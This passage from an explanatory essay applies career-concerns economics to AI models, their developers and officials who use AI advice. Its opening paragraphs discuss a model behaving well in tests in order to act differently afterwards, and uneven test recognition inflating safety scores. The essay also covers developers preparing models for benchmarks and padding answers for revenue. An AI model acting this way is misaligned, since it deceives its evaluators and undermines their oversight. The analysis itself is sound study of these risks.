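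A planned deception would fit a different part of economics, adverse selection, which Rauba and colleagues describe as a case where an agent knows something about itself that the person hiring it does not. A model that behaved well in tests in order to act differently afterwards would be hiding what kind of system it was. The lawyer in Holmström's model can't hide her talent like this, because she needn't know any more about it than the market does. Rauba and colleagues add that supervisors may not see a model's reasoning and can't easily interpret the numbers inside it, which makes such a secret easier to keep.

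The correction that keeps Holmström's market from being fooled also fails when some models recognize tests better than others. Suppose that recognizing a test adds 10 points to every model's safety score. Evaluators who know this can subtract 10 and judge each model correctly. Now suppose it adds 20 points for half of the models and nothing for the rest. If evaluators can't tell which are which and subtract the average of 10, they overrate half of the models by 10 points and underrate the others by 10. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring models will then tend to keep those that are best at recognizing tests.

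Test recognition could also affect the research on incentives. Fable 5 may have helped its teammate in Malenfant's experiment because it prioritized safety, as its stated reasons suggest. But a game with explicit rewards and a teammate in danger also looks a lot like a test of cooperation, and training may have rewarded cooperation in such settings. The less generous behaviour in the other version of the game fits the training explanation a little better, although the two versions differed in several ways.

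### The developer's reputation

A model's developer meets all five conditions more clearly than the model does. Customers are unsure how good a company is at building AI systems, but they can see test scores and try its products, and their opinion decides how much the company earns. The company keeps its name from one model to the next, and its managers act on the prospect of future sales.

Signal jamming in Holmström's sense is therefore most likely at this level. Suppose customers expect every developer to gain 5 points on a well-known test by preparing its model for the questions. They read a score of 80 as a true 75. A developer that doesn't prepare its model, and so scores a true 75, will look like one that deserves 70. So every developer has to prepare, even though customers are not misled on average. Zhang and colleagues note that test scores are often only weakly linked to real-world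 performance, as one would expect if developers put effort into the tests themselves.

A company's commercial interest can also shape how its models behave in everyday use, even if the models have no interest in money. Many developers charge by the length of the text a model processes and produces, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this creates an incentive for needlessly long answers. If a 300-word answer would be enough, a 500-word one brings in two-thirds more revenue for the output, at least until customers notice. Drexler gives the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to make conversations last as long as possible.

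This influence works through training, so it can be hard to distinguish from the preferences of evaluators. A change in pricing could help separate the two. If a developer began to charge a fixed monthly fee and its next model gave shorter answers, while its evaluators and their instructions stayed the same, commercial interest would be the likely explanation. If the answers stayed as long, the evaluators probably liked long answers. If the length depended mainly on whether someone asked the model to write as a lawyer or as a journalist, imitation would explain it better than commercial interest or evaluators' preferences.

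## How do officials' careers affect their use of AI?

When an agency uses AI, its officials still choose the system, decide whether to follow its advice and answer for the results. Their careers can influence those decisions. Suppose a Justice Department lawyer has decided to drop a case, and an AI system recommends bringing it. Concern for her career could push her either way. If she changes her mind, her superiors may wonder what she contributes beyond the system's advice. If she refuses and the system turns out to be right, they may ask why she ignored it.

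### Rejecting good advice to look able

An official may reject an AI system's good advice because accepting it would suggest that the system has better judgment than she does. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. In the model, the official and the system can disagree for two reasons. One is an attention difference, where the system may have found something she overlooked, such as an email that proves fraud. The other is a comprehension difference, where both may have seen the same evidence but disagree about which part of it matters.

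Able officials always know which evidence matters, while less able ones judge this worse than the system does. Each official knows her own ability and cares only about convincing an evaluator, such as the head of her division, that she is able. The evaluator sees what evidence she noticed, how she weighed it, her first decision, the system's recommendation and her final decision. She and the evaluator see the reasons for the recommendation only if the system is interpretable.

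When the system's reasons are visible, officials readily correct an oversight. Able and less able officials all change their minds when they see the email they missed, so changing their minds reveals nothing about their judgment. They don't give way when they disagree with the system about what matters. An able official rightly keeps to her first decision. A less able one would do better to follow the system, but the evaluator would then know that she is less able, so she refuses too. The evaluator doesn't take her refusal as a sign of ability, because he knows that everyone refuses, but the agency loses the benefit of good advice.

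Hiding the system's reasons can solve this problem, because nobody then knows whether it found an email the official had missed or only weighed the evidence differently. If it is likely enough that she missed something, even an able official will change her mind, so a less able one can do the same without harming her reputation.

Suppose that in 60% of disagreements, the system is right because it found decisive evidence that the official missed. In the other 40%, it is always wrong if the official is able, but right 70% of the time if the official is less able. The table shows how often the official's final decision is right after a disagreement.

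| | Able officials | Less able officials | Average if 20% are able | Average if 50% are able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasons, no career concerns | 100% | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Visible reasons, career concerns | 100% | 72% | 78% | 86% |
| Hidden reasons, career concerns | 60% | 88% | 82% | 74% |

Hiding the reasons helps less able officials and harms able ones. In this example, it improves average accuracy only if fewer than about 29% of officials are able. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it improves accuracy whenever able officials are rare enough.

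Hiding an AI system's reasons can also do harm when its recommendation matches the official's own view. Suppose an official plans to drop a case and the system recommends the same, but it has wrongly treated an email as unimportant. An official with good judgment would bring the case if she saw the email, but she won't if she sees only the recommendation.

The model also assumes that any evidence the system finds is real. Hiding the reasons still has an advantage if false findings are rare. But it would make advice less persuasive if officials and systems never overlooked evidence and sometimes saw evidence that wasn't there. A language model sees evidence that isn't there when it cites non-existent court rulings, and a lawyer can't check those citations if they are hidden from her.

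Li and colleagues consider two other remedies. The agency could let evaluators learn which decisions were right, which can help unless officials care far more about their reputations than about being right. Or it could let officials consult the system privately, so that evaluators see only the final decision. In government, private use has the drawback that nobody could later check how much an official had relied on the system.

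### When the adviser is a lobbyist

The model builds on one in Li's *Transparency and Policymaking with Endogenous Information Provision* (2022), in which a politician can look able by defying a lobbyist's advice. An able politician already knows which option is right, but a less able one depends on the lobbyist, who always wants the same option and chooses how much information to provide. If the public knows which option the lobbyist wants, a politician who correctly rejects it looks able, because the lobbyist would often have persuaded a less able politician to choose it.

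Suppose the lobbyist's option is right 30% of the time and half of politicians are able. The lobbyist recommends his option whenever it is right. If politicians care only about making the right decision, less able ones will still follow him if he also recommends it in up to 43% of the cases where it is wrong. If politicians value a perfect reputation as much as being right, they need more convincing, and he can mislead the less able ones in only 40% of those cases.

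An official's concern for her reputation thus improves the lobbyist's advice, though it may worsen the advice if the public doesn't know what the lobbyist wants. The AI system in the later model doesn't adjust its advice to overcome an official's reluctance, so her reluctance doesn't improve the advice.

### The cost of being seen to use AI

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog 2026) tested whether people use AI less when doing so might affect their chances of further work. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US freelancers to identify objects in 50 blurred images each. After each answer, they saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it if it differed from their own. The job paid $10, and a personnel specialist's scores helped decide who would get a second job at twice the pay. For a random third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many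 final answers were right. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers switched to the AI's recommendation on 30.5% of images when the specialist couldn't see them do so and on 26.2% when the specialist could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, about as much as if they had rejected the extra recommendations at random. They would have got 85% right by accepting every recommendation. They knew the specialist was looking for people who would be accurate at the same task with the same AI system.

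The workers seem to have worried about what AI use implied about their judgment. Almog let them choose a compliment to appear in their public feedback. When the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more than average, the share who wanted praise for confidence in their own judgment rose from 12% to 26%. Their fear was realistic, because some workers later rated other workers' records and marked down heavy AI users, even though the raters earned more if they favoured people who went on to do well with AI. Three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

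Two results fit Holmström's theory less well. Almog told half the workers whose switching was visible that the specialist already knew about their good records. Like the published entrance exam, this should have weakened their incentive to impress, but it made no difference. The effect was also no weaker among workers with longer records on the platform. In a companion experiment, Almog found that people avoided AI even when an observer's opinion couldn't affect their earnings, so embarrassment may be part of the explanation.

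Other research also suggests that people think less of colleagues who use AI. *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* (Shein, 2025) describes a study in which employees who used AI seemed less competent and less motivated to their peers. Almog cites a 2025 study in which physicians rated the clinical skills of colleagues who relied on generative AI as weaker. According to HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, women and older workers are especially likely to avoid AI for fear of seeming less capable, but Almog found no difference between men and women.

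All of this evidence comes from outside government. Almog expects the effect to be larger where the criteria for judging people are vaguer, which would make it a particular problem for an agency like the State Department.

### Following advice for cover

Evidence from US courts suggests that officials may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In Kentucky, a judge decides by phone, in a few minutes, whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. A points checklist, much simpler than modern AI, rated each person's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, but officials still calculated the ratings the same way.

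*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 cases to compare these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation. The share of these defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group. New information can't explain most of this increase, because Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright finds that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the high-risk boundary.

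Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for a mistake. Suppose a defendant has a 15% chance of committing a crime if released, and the judge would receive 100 units of criticism if he did. Releasing him then brings her 15 units on average. If requiring money bail brings her 10, because people may criticize her for jailing him needlessly, she will require it. Now suppose she can say that she followed the state's recommendation, which reduces the criticism for a bad release to 60 units. Releasing him now brings her only 9 units on average, so she releases him.

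Albright infers this motive from judges' decisions and doesn't measure blame directly. Judges may also have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. Or they may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for disagreeing, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough of a reason.

Elections provide better evidence that careers affect how judges use algorithms. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and how often defendants missed court or were rearrested changed little. The judges may have followed the algorithm to protect themselves from blame, or simply to look tough on dangerous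 people.

Supervision may give officials more reason to follow a tool's recommendations. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk tool so that it never recommended release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from about 10% to about 5% of decisions. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice. Albright points out that the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the removal of release recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

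Before the change, officers overrode well over half of release recommendations but almost no detention recommendations, according to an extract from *Risk Assessment as Policy*. Fear of blame could explain this difference, because a released person who commits a crime may make the news, while nobody learns what a detained person would have done. But a general preference for detention would produce the same pattern. By contrast, the bail judges in a study by Angelova and colleagues released 67% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining. Those judges had no supervisor to overrule them, though they also used a different tool and dealt with different people.

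Officials can also use an algorithm to justify what they already wanted to do. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. In such cases the score protects the judge but may not change the decision.

### Which motive is stronger?

Some judges ignore algorithms altogether. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with 23 judges and other court officials. Judges routinely ignored a risk tool they called "useless", but that doesn't show they wanted to display their skill. Esthappan cites an example closer to that motive from a southern US court, where judges ignored risk scores because they thought the scores devalued their professional expertise.

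*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90% of the judges it covers made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Less able judges may have overridden it to imitate able ones, as in Li and colleagues' model, but overconfident judges would make the same mistakes.

An official may override AI to appear skilled or follow it to avoid blame, and her choice depends partly on how much blame a mistake brings. Suppose following AI lowers her reputation for skill by 5 points, and she has a 10% chance of making a mistake whether or not she follows it. If blame for a mistake takes away 40 points when she overrides the system and 20 when she follows it, she loses an average of 4 points by overriding and 7 by following, so she relies on her own judgment. If the blame takes away 200 and 100 points instead, she loses an average of 20 by overriding and 15 by following,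 so she follows the system.

| | Ignoring AI to show skill | Following AI for cover |
|---|---|---|
| What the audience judges | The official's talent | Who is to blame for a mistake |
| Mistakes | Minor or hard to see | Serious and conspicuous |
| Source of the recommendation | A tool she may choose to use | A law or her superiors |
| Main evidence | Freelancers identifying images | US bail judges and immigration officers |

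An agency could find out which motive is stronger by hiding the system's recommendations from superiors in a random half of cases. Officials who want to show their skill should follow the system more often in those cases, as Almog's freelancers did when nobody could see them switch. Officials who want to avoid blame should follow it less, because they couldn't point to its recommendation if something went wrong. Keeping recommendations private could therefore help an office where lawyers reject good advice, but in a bail court it could make judges less willing to release people who pose little risk.
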